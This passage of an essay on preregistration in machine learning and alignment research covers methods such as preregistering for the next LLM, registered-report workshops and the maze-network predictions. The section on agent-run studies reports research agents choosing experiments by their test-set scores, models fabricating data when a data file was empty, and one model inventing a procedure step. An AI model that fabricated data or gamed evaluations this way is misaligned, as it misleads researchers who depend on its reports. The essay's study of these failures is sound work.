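| Embargoed registry entry | The same, once the embargo ends | Run the model first |
| Commit on a public host | The plan existed by the time the host or another user recorded it | Run the model first, or post rival plans elsewhere |
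| Commit in a private repository | The order of events according to the authors | Rebuild the history with new dates |
| Hash stamped by an outside service | A file with exactly these contents existed by that date | Stamp many plans and reveal one |
| Hash in the authors' own files | The plan matches the hash | Edit the plan and compute a new hash |

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) combined these methods. It hashed 900 questions on 22 May 2026, amended the legal ones on 25 May, and registered the study on OSF on 27 May. It also published a hash of the frozen project files, which a reader can check with one command. The paper states that the registration came before every model output "reported here", but no registry could prove that there were no earlier, unreported outputs.

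Timestamping the analysis code also helps, because code is harder to reinterpret later than a description in English. *A Method for Automatic Trustworthiness in Study Pre-Registration*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests writing the code before the real data exist and testing it on dummy data, some with an effect built in and some without. If the code finds an effect where none was built in, the plan may allow too many tests. If it misses a built-in effect, the sample may be too small.

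### Testing on a model that nobody can query yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, use a model's public release date to show that the plan came before the results. Researchers settle their prompts and analysis on current models, then register them together with a set of eligible future models. They run the confirmatory test on the first eligible model released afterwards. They may have tried many prompts before registering, but the release date shows that they tried none of them on the model used for the confirmatory test.

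The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for a stranger to apply, or researchers could dismiss an inconvenient model as unsuitable. The paper recommends naming the model families and setting limits in advance on things like price, benchmark scores and the share of unreadable answers.

To measure the protection, the three researchers chose two tasks with no real effect to find. In the first, models judged whether a human or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from a machine learning conference. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the researchers assumed that none were written by AI. They counted a result of 3% or more as a successful hack.

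The second task used 100 pairs of food diaries, each pair covering two consecutive days of one person's eating. Models had to say on which day the person ate fewer calories. A dishonest researcher might want the answer to be the second day, to show that a diet intervention in between had worked. There had been no intervention, and the second day was lower about half the time. The result counted as a hack if the model chose the second day in at least 53% of its valid answers.

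The researchers tried 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some prompts hinted at the desired answer or included worked examples. Other configurations changed the sampling settings or presented the items in batches of ten. Let H(m, c) be 1 if configuration c hacks model m and 0 if it does not, and let m′ be the next released model that gives usable answers with c. The mitigation rate is the share of hacks that fail on the next model:

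mitigation rate = (number of cases with H(m, c) = 1 and H(m′, c) = 0) / (number of cases with H(m, c) = 1 and a next model m′)

The mitigation rate was 17 of 23 hacks (73.9%) in the review task and 32 of 44 (72.7%) in the diet task. The researchers also followed their own protocol, registering the study on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Seven configurations had hacked the previous model, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. The mitigation rate stayed at 60% or more when the researchers assumed a cunning researcher would register the configuration with the highest score or the best record so far.

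Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of only 10.3 days for the next model. Waiting for a newer model would not have been enough on its own, because at least one configuration hacked four of the six models released after the registration, and a researcher who hadn't committed to a configuration could have found it. Researchers could also register many plans privately and reveal only the one that worked, though Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicates and that OSF eventually makes embargoed plans public.

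### Would the hacks have vanished anyway?

The diet result looks less impressive when compared with chance. A fair coin flipped 100 times has about a 31% chance of landing heads at least 53 times. If models' answers behaved like coin flips, nearly a third of all configurations would "hack" a model by luck, and about 69% of those hacks would disappear on any fresh draw, even from the same model. The observed figure was 73% (95% confidence interval 58% to 84%). In the registered test, five of the six diet hacks disappeared, and at least five would disappear by luck alone about 40% of the time.

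The paper's full table of results also supports this. After a hack in the diet task, the next model produced another in 12 of 44 cases (27%), compared with 31 of 129 cases (24%) after a result that was not a hack. A hack on one model therefore barely predicted a hack on the next. The paper gives 59% as the threshold for statistical significance, and only two of the 44 hacks reached it. Most scored close to 50%, and few researchers could have published them as findings.

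This weakens the claim that hacks fail because models differ, at least for this task. The obvious control would be to rerun the same model on new diaries that contain no effect. Thomas and colleagues reran the same models on resampled diaries, but only after building in a true effect of 55% or more. They wanted to check that the protocol would not miss real findings, and it detected them about as often as the same-model reruns did.

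Coin flips are only a rough comparison, because a model tends to repeat its answers when it is given the same diaries again. Two of the configurations differed only in a sampling setting that should have no effect at temperature zero, so the second was in effect an accidental rerun of the first. The first hacked five models, and the second hacked four of the same five. Switching to a new model therefore did give researchers a fresh draw, but switching to new diaries might also do so.

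The review task is better evidence that models differ. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 11% to 13% of the reviews as AI-written when it received them in batches of ten, but none when it received them one at a time. The next models to give usable answers labelled none even in batches. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Even here, though, 10 of the 23 hacks were exactly at the 3% threshold, where a single changed answer would have counted as a success for the protocol.

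The protocol works even if models don't differ, because it limits researchers to one attempt on a model they could not have tried before, and outsiders can check this. Suppose again that answers are coin flips and that a researcher can choose among 11 independent configurations. At the 59% threshold, committing to one configuration in advance cuts the chance of a false positive from about 39% to about 4%. At the looser 53% threshold, it only cuts the chance from 98% to 31%, so the protocol cannot make up for a weak test. It also doesn't protect against a leading question that sways every model in the same direction.

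The method can test claims about language models in general, but not a claim about one named model, such as that GPT-5.5 flatters its users or that a particular model is safe to release, because the result would come from a different model. A partial substitute is to make the test depend on random numbers that have not been generated yet. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* sealed its plan before anyone generated the random assignment for the experiment. A team studying a named model could similarly register a large pool of questions and later use a public random number to choose which ones count. That would prevent the team from picking questions that happen to support its claim, but not from picking a prompt that biases the answers to all of them.

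### When an agent runs the study

AI agents can now run a study from hypothesis to finished paper, and some search for good results without being asked. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which run several experiments and choose which to report. The researchers reversed the test scores of five candidate experiments, so that the one with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. Both systems still favoured the experiments with high test scores, which amounts to choosing a method by its performance on the test set.

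A reader would struggle to notice such flaws from the finished paper alone. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for them. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about as good as guessing, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code.

Other tests of agents have had more favourable results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examined the code and raw model calls behind two agent-written papers. It found that the agents had started with marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results, although 7 of 11 collaborators had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking. In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) gave seven models 33 tasks that no one could honestly complete. None of the models peeked at test data or reported only flattering metrics, but all seven made up data when the data file was empty, though some disclosed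 it. One model, asked to turn an incomplete laboratory notebook into a full procedure, invented a centrifuge speed and attributed it to a "literature correlation" step.

An agent that can invent a step in a procedure can also write a convincing plan after the fact, so a plausible rationale is no evidence that the plan came first. Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work* describes how two finance professors searched more than 30,000 possible stock-market signals and kept 95. They then had a language model write four papers about each signal, with a different theoretical explanation every time. All 380 papers had hypotheses that came after the results.

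A trustworthy record has to include failures. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that typical systems keep no record of the comparisons they discard. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) required an agent to commit each plan before the experiments that used it and to keep append-only records. A model from another company then reran the analysis and checked that the plans preceded the results. Fujimura reported all five evaluation runs and disclosed that the decision to count the pilot among them came after three of the later results were known. But the agent itself maintained the repository, so the dates have the same weakness as any private git history.

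Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CONFIRM*, take more of the record out of the agent's control. Their system, built for brain-imaging research, hashes and locks the plan before anyone reads the outcome data. Ordinary code then runs the analysis and decides which findings the agent may report. To correct for multiple testing, it uses

M = max(M₀, M_history, M_observed)

where M₀ is the number of tests the agent declared, M_history the number in its log, and M_observed the number of features the code actually fitted. An agent that declares one test but has logged twenty must meet the standard for twenty.

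On 150 claims with deliberate flaws, CONFIRM wrongly approved at most 3%, compared with 23% to 38% for the alternatives. Its designers chose flaws that violate the requirements it enforces, so the test does not show how it would handle a trick they had not foreseen. It was also strict, approving at most 61% of the claims that published research supports. Systems that enforce preregistration also work only if they are switched on. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* reports that its team wrote a program to block publication of any result without an earlier plan, but found no evidence that the program had ever been connected.

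Someone also has to read the logs. In *FARS* (2026), reviewers checked papers written by an automated system against the code, logs and raw outputs, and 16.7% of their reviews recorded a formal integrity violation. This checking is slow, but other agents can help. The system in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) saves checkpoints as it works so that separate audit agents can trace each claim back to its evidence. Scientists working with the audit agents found 14 times as many real errors as scientists who reviewed the work by hand.

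Even with a perfect log, an agent's operator could start the agent ten times and publish only the run that worked. To prevent this, someone other than the operator would have to count the runs. The company that supplies the model could do so, or a registry could require an entry before each session. This may be easier to arrange for agents than for people, since an agent's model calls can all pass through a system that the operator does not control.

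## Having the plan reviewed before the experiment is run

A timestamp shows when researchers finished a plan, but not whether the plan is good. A registry stores plans without checking them, so it could not have caught the mismatched questions in Gringras's sycophancy test. A reviewer might have caught them in a registered report, where reviewers assess the plan before the experiment is run.

### How a registered report works

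Suppose the team that planned ten training runs to study sycophancy wants to publish its experiment this way.

1. The team writes the first half of a paper, with the question, the earlier research, the hypothesis, the method and the analysis. It can include its pilot but not the main experiment.
2. Reviewers judge the proposal without results. They ask whether the question is worth answering and whether the experiment could answer it. They might want the team to try its 200 questions on a model deliberately trained to flatter, to show that the questions can detect sycophancy at all.
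3. The team revises the plan. If the editor is satisfied, the venue gives in-principle acceptance.
4. The team runs the experiment and keeps a record of anything it does differently.
5. The team adds the results and its conclusions. Reviewers check that it carried out the plan and that the conclusions follow from the data. They can't reject the paper because the fine-tuning made no difference.

The team gets advice before it pays for ten training runs, and it can publish even if the experiment finds no effect. But it has to wait for the reviews, show its idea to possible rivals, and publish a result it may dislike. Reviewers can improve the experiment before it is run, but they have to read the paper twice, and at the proposal stage they have no results that could reveal a faulty design. The venue avoids publication bias, but it can no longer reject a paper for a dull result, and it may reserve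 a place for a study that is never submitted.

### The trial in computer vision

Machine learning researchers first tried the format on a small scale. *Should We Preregister Experiments In Computer Vision?* (Henriques, Albanie and colleagues, 2019) invited proposals for a workshop at that year's International Conference on Computer Vision.

Some proponents of reviewing plans before experiments are run worried more about benchmarks than about p-hacking. They argued that reviewers tend to favour small improvements in a benchmark score and so reject good ideas before anyone has developed them. Authors respond by adding unrelated improvements until they beat the record, which makes it hard to tell what the main idea contributed. Ideas that fail go unpublished, so other groups waste time trying them again.

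Henriques and colleagues also promised that separating hypotheses from their tests would raise the statistical significance of the results. That wording is imprecise, because registering a study gives readers more reason to trust its p-value but doesn't lower it. In psychology, registered reports have produced fewer positive results than ordinary papers.

Authors had to submit their proposals by 20 July, which left three weeks for review before the experiments, which could run from 10 August to 26 October. VisionBib's *Journals starting with prer* (2021), part of a computer vision bibliography, lists seven papers from the workshop. Five of them appear in the open-access proceedings, CVF's *Should We Pre-Register Experiments in Computer Vision?* (2019).

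### The NeurIPS workshops

Three of the organisers then took the idea to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. *The pre-registration experiment* (Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues, 2020) proposed a full pilot covering all of machine learning. The workshop took place online on 11 December 2020, and its speakers included Yoshua Bengio, on researchers' incentives, and Joelle Pineau, on whether preregistration could make machine learning more reproducible. After several requests to repeat the event, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues held another in December 2021 (*The pre-registration workshop*).

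The 2021 workshop's website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, describes the procedure. Authors submitted up to five pages, without experimental results, by 19 September. Reviewers had a week to read the proposals, authors had another week to reply, and the organisers announced their decisions on 22 October. Authors presented their plans at the workshop on 13 December and could submit a full paper until the following spring. Papers that passed another review would appear in the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research* (PMLR), a series that also publishes papers from several established conferences.

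In that final review, reviewers only had to decide whether the authors had made a "good-faith attempt" to complete the experiments they had proposed. Journals normally hold authors more closely to the plan, but machine learning experiments often run into unforeseen problems, and a strict rule would have punished authors for reporting them honestly.

PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020) contains 23 results papers, but the organisers must have accepted at least 24 proposals, because one of the eight they chose for talks is missing from the volume. Chase Dowling's summary of that talk, *Policy Convergence Under the Influence of Antagonistic Agents in Markov Games* (2020), describes an accepted proposal with results "forthcoming in PMLR". The other seven became papers.

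The next year went much worse. The website lists ten accepted proposals, but the computer science bibliography dblp lists only three results papers in its entry *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021, Virtual* (2021).

The other seven teams may have run out of time or published elsewhere, which the workshop allowed because it did not count a proposal as a formal publication. Some may also have lost interest after disappointing early results. In that case there would still be publication bias despite in-principle acceptance, because a venue can't publish a null result that nobody submits. But the list of accepted proposals is public, so anyone can see which studies are missing, which isn't possible with an ordinary conference volume.

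### What happened to the predictions

Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, studied networks that keep learning while they perform a task. Each connection grows stronger or weaker according to a rule based on the activity of the two neurons it joins. In an earlier system, every connection had its own rule. The researchers predicted that networks would cope better with unfamiliar conditions if many connections shared a few rules. They took the idea from biology, where an animal's genome is far too small to specify all the wiring in its brain.

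The researchers planned to test seven degrees of sharing on a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated racing car. They dropped the two versions with the least sharing because these needed too much memory. The other five barely moved the robot, each averaging no more than 3 units, compared with 928 for a network with separate rules. After one version also failed on the car, the researchers skipped the rest and tried to find the fault. They report several attempted repairs in a section labelled "post-hoc", the best of which reached 555 units.

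Palm and colleagues conclude that the results do not support their hypothesis. But the results are also only weak evidence against it, because a network that can't learn the ordinary task can't be used to test whether sharing rules helps with unfamiliar ones. In parallel work, Risi and another researcher found that networks with far fewer rules generalised better when the rules started out separate and similar ones were merged during training. The reviewers of the proposal could have asked for a pilot showing that the shared-rule network could learn something. Without one, the workshop had promised to publish an experiment that might not be able to test the hypothesis.

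*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Simulated Cerebellum* (Liu, Li and Chen, 2020) is about adversarial examples, inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause a network to misclassify them. Liu, Li and Chen predicted that three features of the cerebellum, a brain region involved in learning movements, would protect a simulated version of it: its great width, its sparse connections, and long-term depression, a lasting weakening of connections after prolonged stimulation. They thought the question suited preregistration because either answer would be interesting.

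The table gives the percentage of handwritten digits that each model classified correctly under a weaker and a stronger version of the same attack.

| Model | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional deep network | 48.2 | 0.0 |
| Simulation without sparse connections or long-term depression | 14.8 | 1.2 |
| Full cerebellum simulation | 55.8 | 4.9 |
| Full simulation, handling one image at a time | 95.2 | 48.0 |

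Liu and colleagues reported that none of the three features produced a significant improvement. Yet under the weaker attack, the full simulation scored 41 points higher than the version without sparse connections or long-term depression. Their conclusion is defensible, because most of that gain disappeared under the stronger attack and the features made little difference on a second set of images. But the reviewers had approved a plan that didn't specify how large an improvement would count as success, so Liu and colleagues had to decide after they had seen the results.

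The paper's most striking result is in an appendix. When the researchers trained and attacked the simulation one image at a time, instead of in batches of 50, it resisted even the stronger attack about half the time. They had not predicted this, and they suspected that they had tuned the attack badly for single images, which would make the simulation seem more resistant than it was. An ordinary submission might well have led with a score of 95.2%, but this paper had already been accepted, so the researchers had no need to play up the result.

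They disclosed that they had used larger batches to save time and tested wider networks than planned. They had also left out a check for gradient masking, a fault that makes a model falsely appear robust by causing attacks to fail. They considered the check unnecessary because they had found no considerable improvement, but it might have shown whether the 41-point gain was real. They did not list the increase in the attack's step size from 0.01 to 0.1 among their changes, though the plan allowed them to tune the attack.

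Chandra, Desai and colleagues (2020), in *On Initial Pools for Deep Active Learning*, changed much more. In active learning, a model helps choose which examples people label next. Researchers usually pick the first batch at random, and this team predicted that a more careful choice would produce more accurate models, but it mostly didn't. One method on one of four image datasets started about 11 points behind and finished ahead in six of seven set-ups. The team had tried four methods on each dataset, so one such pattern could easily be luck. They called it a trend worth investigating and did not claim it confirmed the prediction.

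Before the team ran the experiments, the reviewers approved three methods that the team then replaced with two newer, stronger ones. The team also ran each main experiment three times instead of five, tested seven of the ten planned active learning techniques, and dropped an experiment that mixed easy and hard images. A single run of one technique took over 100 hours on a graphics card. The team disclosed all these changes, and PMLR published the paper.

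If authors can replace the main methods after acceptance, it is unclear what the acceptance covered. But holding this team to outdated methods would have produced a result that few people wanted. A sensible compromise would have been to ask the reviewers to approve the replacements before the experiments began.

The workshop published successes as well as failures. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found that image classifiers are consistently more accurate on some categories than on others, and that training them to resist adversarial examples seems to widen the gap. When the researchers tried to narrow it, overall accuracy or robustness fell.

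### Why the workshops stopped

The dblp listing for the *NIPS Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* ends with the 2021 volume. The organisers do not appear to have published a reason.

The fall from 23 papers to three is an obvious possible explanation, though it could itself have resulted from something else, such as organisers or authors having less time. Authors also had to satisfy reviewers twice and run a full set of experiments for only a workshop paper, when the same work might have earned a place at a main conference if the results were good. The format therefore appealed more to people with risky ideas than to those who expected to succeed.

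In empirical software engineering, which studies how people write and maintain programs, the Mining Software Repositories conference has reviewed plans since 2020 in partnership with the journal *Empirical Software Engineering*, which considers the finished studies. Authors can discuss their plan at a conference and get a journal article without finishing the experiment by the next conference deadline. Other conferences in the field have adopted the same arrangement. They have generally reserved in-principle acceptance for confirmatory studies, because an exploratory study is hard to judge before there are results.

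Some researchers want to bring the format back to machine learning. *Taming the Beast* proposes registered reports for applied machine learning, to make methods more rigorous and limit researcher degrees of freedom. Applied work may be the easiest place to start, because a team that uses machine learning to study depression, for example, can submit to a psychology journal that already accepts registered reports. There are few such options for research on new ways to train networks, since Gundersen found no journals that accepted registered reports among the top 20 AI journals in 2021.

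### NeurIPS chose to check papers afterwards

In 2026 NeurIPS adopted a different remedy, making the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track of the conference on an experimental basis (*Call for Reproducibility Papers*, 2026). Participants test claims from papers that leading machine learning conferences and journals have published since 2025. NeurIPS welcomes successful, partial and failed replications.

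Participants must first have a paper accepted by *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that Hugo Larochelle presented to the 2021 preregistration workshop when it was new. The 2026 track considers papers that TMLR accepted between 20 June 2025 and 30 September 2026. A committee then checks mainly that each paper fits the track. Authors will present the selected papers at NeurIPS in Sydney (6 to 13 December), but the papers will not appear in the conference proceedings.

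A replication can provide better evidence than a registered plan because someone else has repeated the experiment. Researchers can also run one without the original team's cooperation and without waiting for permission. These are large advantages in a field where most researchers would never volunteer for an extra round of review.

But replicators can only test published results. The new track might expose a lucky result, perhaps after others have built on it, but other teams' failed attempts at the same idea would stay unpublished. If all those teams had completed registered reports, readers would have seen the failures as well as the success. Reviewers of a plan can also ask for a missing control before anyone spends money on the experiment, whereas a replicator may have to rerun the whole experiment to add one.

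The call does not require participants to register their plans, although replicators can also adjust a study until it gives the answer they want. TMLR's reviewers see the paper after the replicators know the outcome, so they can't easily tell whether this has happened. NeurIPS could largely fix this by asking participants to deposit a short plan before they run their experiments.

### A registry for safety experiments

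Aaron Scher's post *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, written during a training programme for alignment researchers, sketches something closer to a registered report. Researchers would submit their protocols to a registry before running their experiments. Ideally, the registry would be linked to a journal that welcomed negative and neutral results, so that researchers could be guaranteed publication.

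Scher hoped this would stop people from repeating one another's failures. He also suggested that automated researchers might use the negative results to forecast how an AI system will behave, a use medical registries were not designed for. Deploying AI safely may require complicated forecasts of this kind, and no person could read thousands of small studies to make them. If automated researchers could, the negative results would be useful even if few people looked at them.

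He went on to list many reasons why it might not work:

- A failed experiment is almost no evidence against a technique unless the researchers were competent. Somebody would have to check the quality, and the people best able to do that may have better uses for their time.
- Some safety research is private and would never enter the registry.
- Researchers should not have to publish a dangerous finding because they registered the experiment. Withholding it after registration could itself give too much away.
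- If the registry left out hazardous topics, the gaps could show a novice where to look. Scher distrusted this argument, because it would count against any clear map of the field.
- Writing up a failure takes effort, and few people will bother if their colleagues don't respect the venue. The registry would need support from many researchers at once.

Scher also worried that people would copy one another's choice of topic, though he thought a registry could also keep them from all trying the same bad idea. He concluded that the proposal did not seem very good, given the resources it would need and its chances of success. He preferred less demanding measures, such as small grants for writing up negative results, or having well-known researchers speak in favour of publishing them.

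The objection about competence is weaker for registered reports than for a plain registry of failures, because reviewers examine the method in advance. They can still miss problems, as they did with the shared-rule networks. A venue could agree beforehand that if a finding is dangerous, the researchers will show it to the editor and publish only a notice that they are withholding it. That would protect the details, though Scher is right that people would learn something from the notice. It is harder to see what would persuade a company to register private experiments, or a busy researcher to write up a failure for a journal that few people read.

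Language models may reduce the work for human reviewers. *norregel* (2026), a test of how well models know figures in Norwegian law, used a group of AI agents to audit its plan. The agents found a question with a wrong answer in the key, an exclusion rule that existed only as a recommendation, answer formats that the scoring program couldn't read, and hypotheses that nobody could test without asking the author what they meant. The author fixed these faults in an addendum, published the plan on 16 October 2026, and began the main runs 27 minutes later, a schedule too fast for a panel of human reviewers.

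Faults like these can ruin experiments, so an audit like this is worth doing even for an informal plan. *norregel* still lists 13 deviations, so the audit did not catch everything. The author directed the agents and decided what to do about their findings, which gives an outsider less reason to trust the audit than an independent review. The audit also comes with no promise to publish.

A reviewed plan still depends on the people and software that carry it out. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), a study of how AI systems learn to combine what they know, reports five AI-assisted rulings on its protocol and states that they were not peer review. The plan prohibited looking at any outcome until all sixty training runs had finished, but the software evaluated each run as soon as it finished. The researchers then saw results before they corrected a denominator error and reached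 their verdict. They disclosed the breach and reported that they had not changed the scientific protocol in response to the results.

A peer-reviewed journal for AI alignment, announced in 2026, plans to pay its reviewers, which would address one of Scher's worries more directly. Its founders hope to eventually publish papers about a month after submission. They intend to start with conceptual and theoretical research, and experiments that inform it, because they think existing conferences serve that work badly.

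Their announcement does not mention null results or registered reports. When a reader asked whether the journal would accept papers based on their experimental set-up, one organiser replied that the editorial board would decide but that it was probably a low priority. The organiser expected less publication bias in foundational research than in experimental psychology, and compared the proposal to preregistering papers in numerical mathematics. The journal also does not plan to publish replications of empirical work at first, though another organiser saw a strong case for them.

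This is reasonable for a journal of theory, but it leaves the experiments that Scher had in mind without a venue. The organiser who answered the question asked to hear more from anyone who thinks alignment research has a serious problem with publication bias. Measuring that problem would require counting the experiments that researchers ran but never published, and without a registry there is no list of them.

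## Writing down predictions before an alignment experiment

Alignment researchers often start by exploring a network's internals before they have a plan that anyone could review. They can still write down what they expect to find, which takes a few minutes and needs no one's permission. Alex Turner, one of the researchers behind shard theory, did this with a small team in a 2023 project on a maze-solving network, then invited the public to make predictions too.

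### The network and the questionnaire

Shard theory holds that training gives an AI system many separate drives instead of one overall goal. Each drive, or shard, has most influence in situations like those that earned reward during training. To look for such drives, Turner and two trainees, Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer, studied a network that other researchers had trained to steer a mouse through a maze from the bottom left corner. In training, the network earned a reward whenever the mouse reached a piece of cheese, which always lay in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right instead. Safety researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

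Turner, posting as TurnTrout, invited readers of *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023) to guess what the team had found. Turner asked four open questions, such as which features of a maze would affect whether the mouse went for the cheese. Readers were also asked for 45 probabilities about, for example, whether the network had a single goal and how many of its internal values the team would have to edit to send the mouse elsewhere.

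Each team member had been recording predictions throughout the project, to guard against hindsight bias and to notice which results they could have foreseen and which had surprised them. Turner also promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive or confirmed the team's hunches. This promise was useful to readers because researchers seldom publish failures, but Turner made it after the first phase of experiments and so already knew some of the results.

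### What the team expected and what it found

The main behavioural prediction concerned mazes in which the path to the cheese and the path to the top right corner split at a fork, which the team called the decision square. On a conventional view of reinforcement learning (training by reward), only the walking distance from the decision square to the cheese should matter, because a longer walk delays the reward. Turner expected from shard theory that straight-line distance would matter too, so that nearby cheese would attract the mouse even from behind a wall. A test of this prediction was the only behavioural experiment Turner had proposed before the project began.

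Turner, Mini and colleagues reported finding the effect in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, posted on 11 March 2023. They ran the network in 10,000 mazes and fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model of a yes-or-no outcome, to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. At a given walking distance, the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when the straight-line distance between them was greater.

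The effect looked less certain by October, when the team published a paper under the same title. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, found that leaving straight-line distance out of a three-factor model lowered its accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. On a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving it out did not lower accuracy. Across 13 networks trained with the cheese in regions of different sizes, a greater straight-line distance discouraged the mouse in nine, had no effect in three and slightly encouraged it in one, whereas a greater walking distance discouraged it in all 13. Mini and colleagues still suspected that both distances matter, but they were more cautious about straight-line distance, the one Turner had predicted.

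The team had also expected the mouse to choose the cheese more often when the decision square was near the top right corner, since that resembled its training. The March regression showed the opposite, and Turner and colleagues admitted that they were confused. They later judged the reversal a statistical artifact, caused by putting several overlapping measures of distance into one model. They were probably right, because the decision square's distance from the corner, used alone, predicted the mouse's choice no better than assuming that it always gets the cheese. But the successful prediction came from the same regression and had a similar weakness, since straight-line and walking distance had a correlation of 0.89. Researchers are more inclined to recheck results that contradict their expectations. To its credit, this team rechecked both results and lost some confidence in the successful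 prediction.

The team so strongly expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal that it dismissed mazes where the mouse went to neither place as exceptions. It noticed the mistake only shortly before publishing.

Turner's boldest prediction was about whether Turner's first idea for editing the maze network could also quickly change a language model's values. The idea used the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an image of the maze. The team recorded these with the cheese present and with it absent, and called the difference the "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector as the mouse moved, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese, without any retraining. After seeing this work in a few mazes, Turner gave a 60% credence that the same method could quickly change a language model's values. On 4 March 2023, Turner lowered that to 35% because similar vectors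 had failed in the maze network. Five days later, Turner raised it to 65% after further results and some related research.

In 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot whose altered activations made it keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Turner returned to the March post to claim credit, and described the original 60% as a credence that the technique would be "a big deal" for language models. The recorded prediction was about changing a model's values, which isn't quite the same. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* points out that Golden Gate Claude just blurted out mentions of the bridge rather than strategically steering conversations towards it, as a system that valued talking about it might. Most methods that alter activations have also controlled language models less well than ordinary prompting or fine-tuning. Turner did spot an important technique early,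 but nobody can say whether the 60% prediction came true, because Turner never specified what would count as changing a model's values.

The researchers recorded no prediction for the project's best-known finding. Grietzer noticed that one part of the network, channel 55, had positive values wherever the cheese was. Turner had a hunch that moving those values would move the mouse, tried it at once, and found that raising a single activation often drew the mouse to a chosen spot. According to the March post, Turner "failed to book predictions before finding out", so nobody can now tell how confident Turner was. This mistake is easy to make because an exciting idea makes it harder to stop and write down a prediction first.

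Turner had promised to publish the team's own answers in a retrospective, and the March post again promised a review of the predictions. Neither appears to have come out. A copy of the questionnaire on Turner's own website contains no answers and omits the promise. Outsiders therefore know only the predictions the team chose to mention. Some of those failed, which suggests the team was being honest, but outsiders cannot work out how accurate its predictions were overall.

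### Scoring one question

For one item, readers estimated the probability that the team could easily steer the mouse to a range of destinations in at least 75% of randomly generated mazes by editing at most 0.01% of the network's activations. One reader answered 15% and another 35%.

The edit to channel 55 changed one of the 32,768 activations in a layer about halfway through the network, or 0.003%, which is well under the limit. It is much less clear whether the edit worked in 75% of mazes. In March, the team wrote that the edit worked reliably when the target was in the upper right and less reliably elsewhere, and that nobody had measured its reliability across mazes.

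Mini and colleagues later measured how likely the mouse was to take each step of the direct route to a target. In 13-by-13 mazes, the probability averaged about 0.65 per step. At that rate, the mouse would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 1% of the time, although it could wander and still arrive. They did not report the share of mazes in which steering worked, so the statement could reasonably be judged true or false, and the readers' Brier scores depend heavily on that judgment.

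| Credence | Score if the statement is true | Score if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | (1 − 0.15)² = 0.72 | 0.15² = 0.02 |
| 35% | (1 − 0.35)² = 0.42 | 0.35² = 0.12 |

Lower scores are better, so the more sceptical reader wins only if the statement is false. This is why a prediction needs a precise resolution criterion. Turner did not say how many squares made up "a range of maze destinations" or how often the mouse had to reach them. The reader who gave 15% pointed out that "activation" was also ambiguous. If a whole channel counted as one activation, the edit changed one of 128, or 0.8%, which is far over the limit. Editing eleven activations at once let the team steer the mouse slightly better, but that is 0.03% of the layer, which is also over the limit.

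The two readers also seem to have answered different questions. The one who gave 35% copied out a version of the question that didn't mention 75% of mazes, so the wording had probably changed while people were still responding. The shorter version is easier to satisfy, so ranking the two readers by their scores would be unfair. An organiser should finalise the wording before anyone answers.

A version that a stranger could resolve might read:

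> The team will generate 100 mazes from random seeds 0 to 99, remove the cheese, and pick five target squares at random in each. For each target, it may edit up to three of the 32,768 activations in the named layer. Steering works in a maze if the mouse reaches at least four of the five targets within twice the length of the shortest route. The statement is true if steering works in at least 75 mazes.

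Two other items began with "We will conclude that". For one, readers had to predict whether Turner's team would conclude that the network combined a part that pursued cheese with a part that pursued the corner. They had to guess how the team would interpret its evidence as well as how the network worked. One reader replied "conclude what you want%". The wording also makes the team the judge of its own prediction, and this team had already overlooked mazes that didn't fit the two goals it expected. It is better to name a measurement, or at least a judge who has made no prediction.

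Once the criterion is clear, the Brier score rewards people for stating what they really believe. Suppose someone believes a statement has probability q but reports p. They can expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p = q. A reader who believes 15% can expect a score of about 0.13 by saying so and 0.15 by rounding down to zero. A single score is mostly luck, so people should average over many questions. They should be careful with overlapping ones. Turner asked about editing 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% of activations, and anyone who was badly wrong about the first would probably do badly on the others too.

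### What predictions leave free

An informal prediction tests how well researchers understand what they are studying. But Ledgerwood's distinction implies that it leaves them free to analyse the results however they like, as one of the maze experiments shows.

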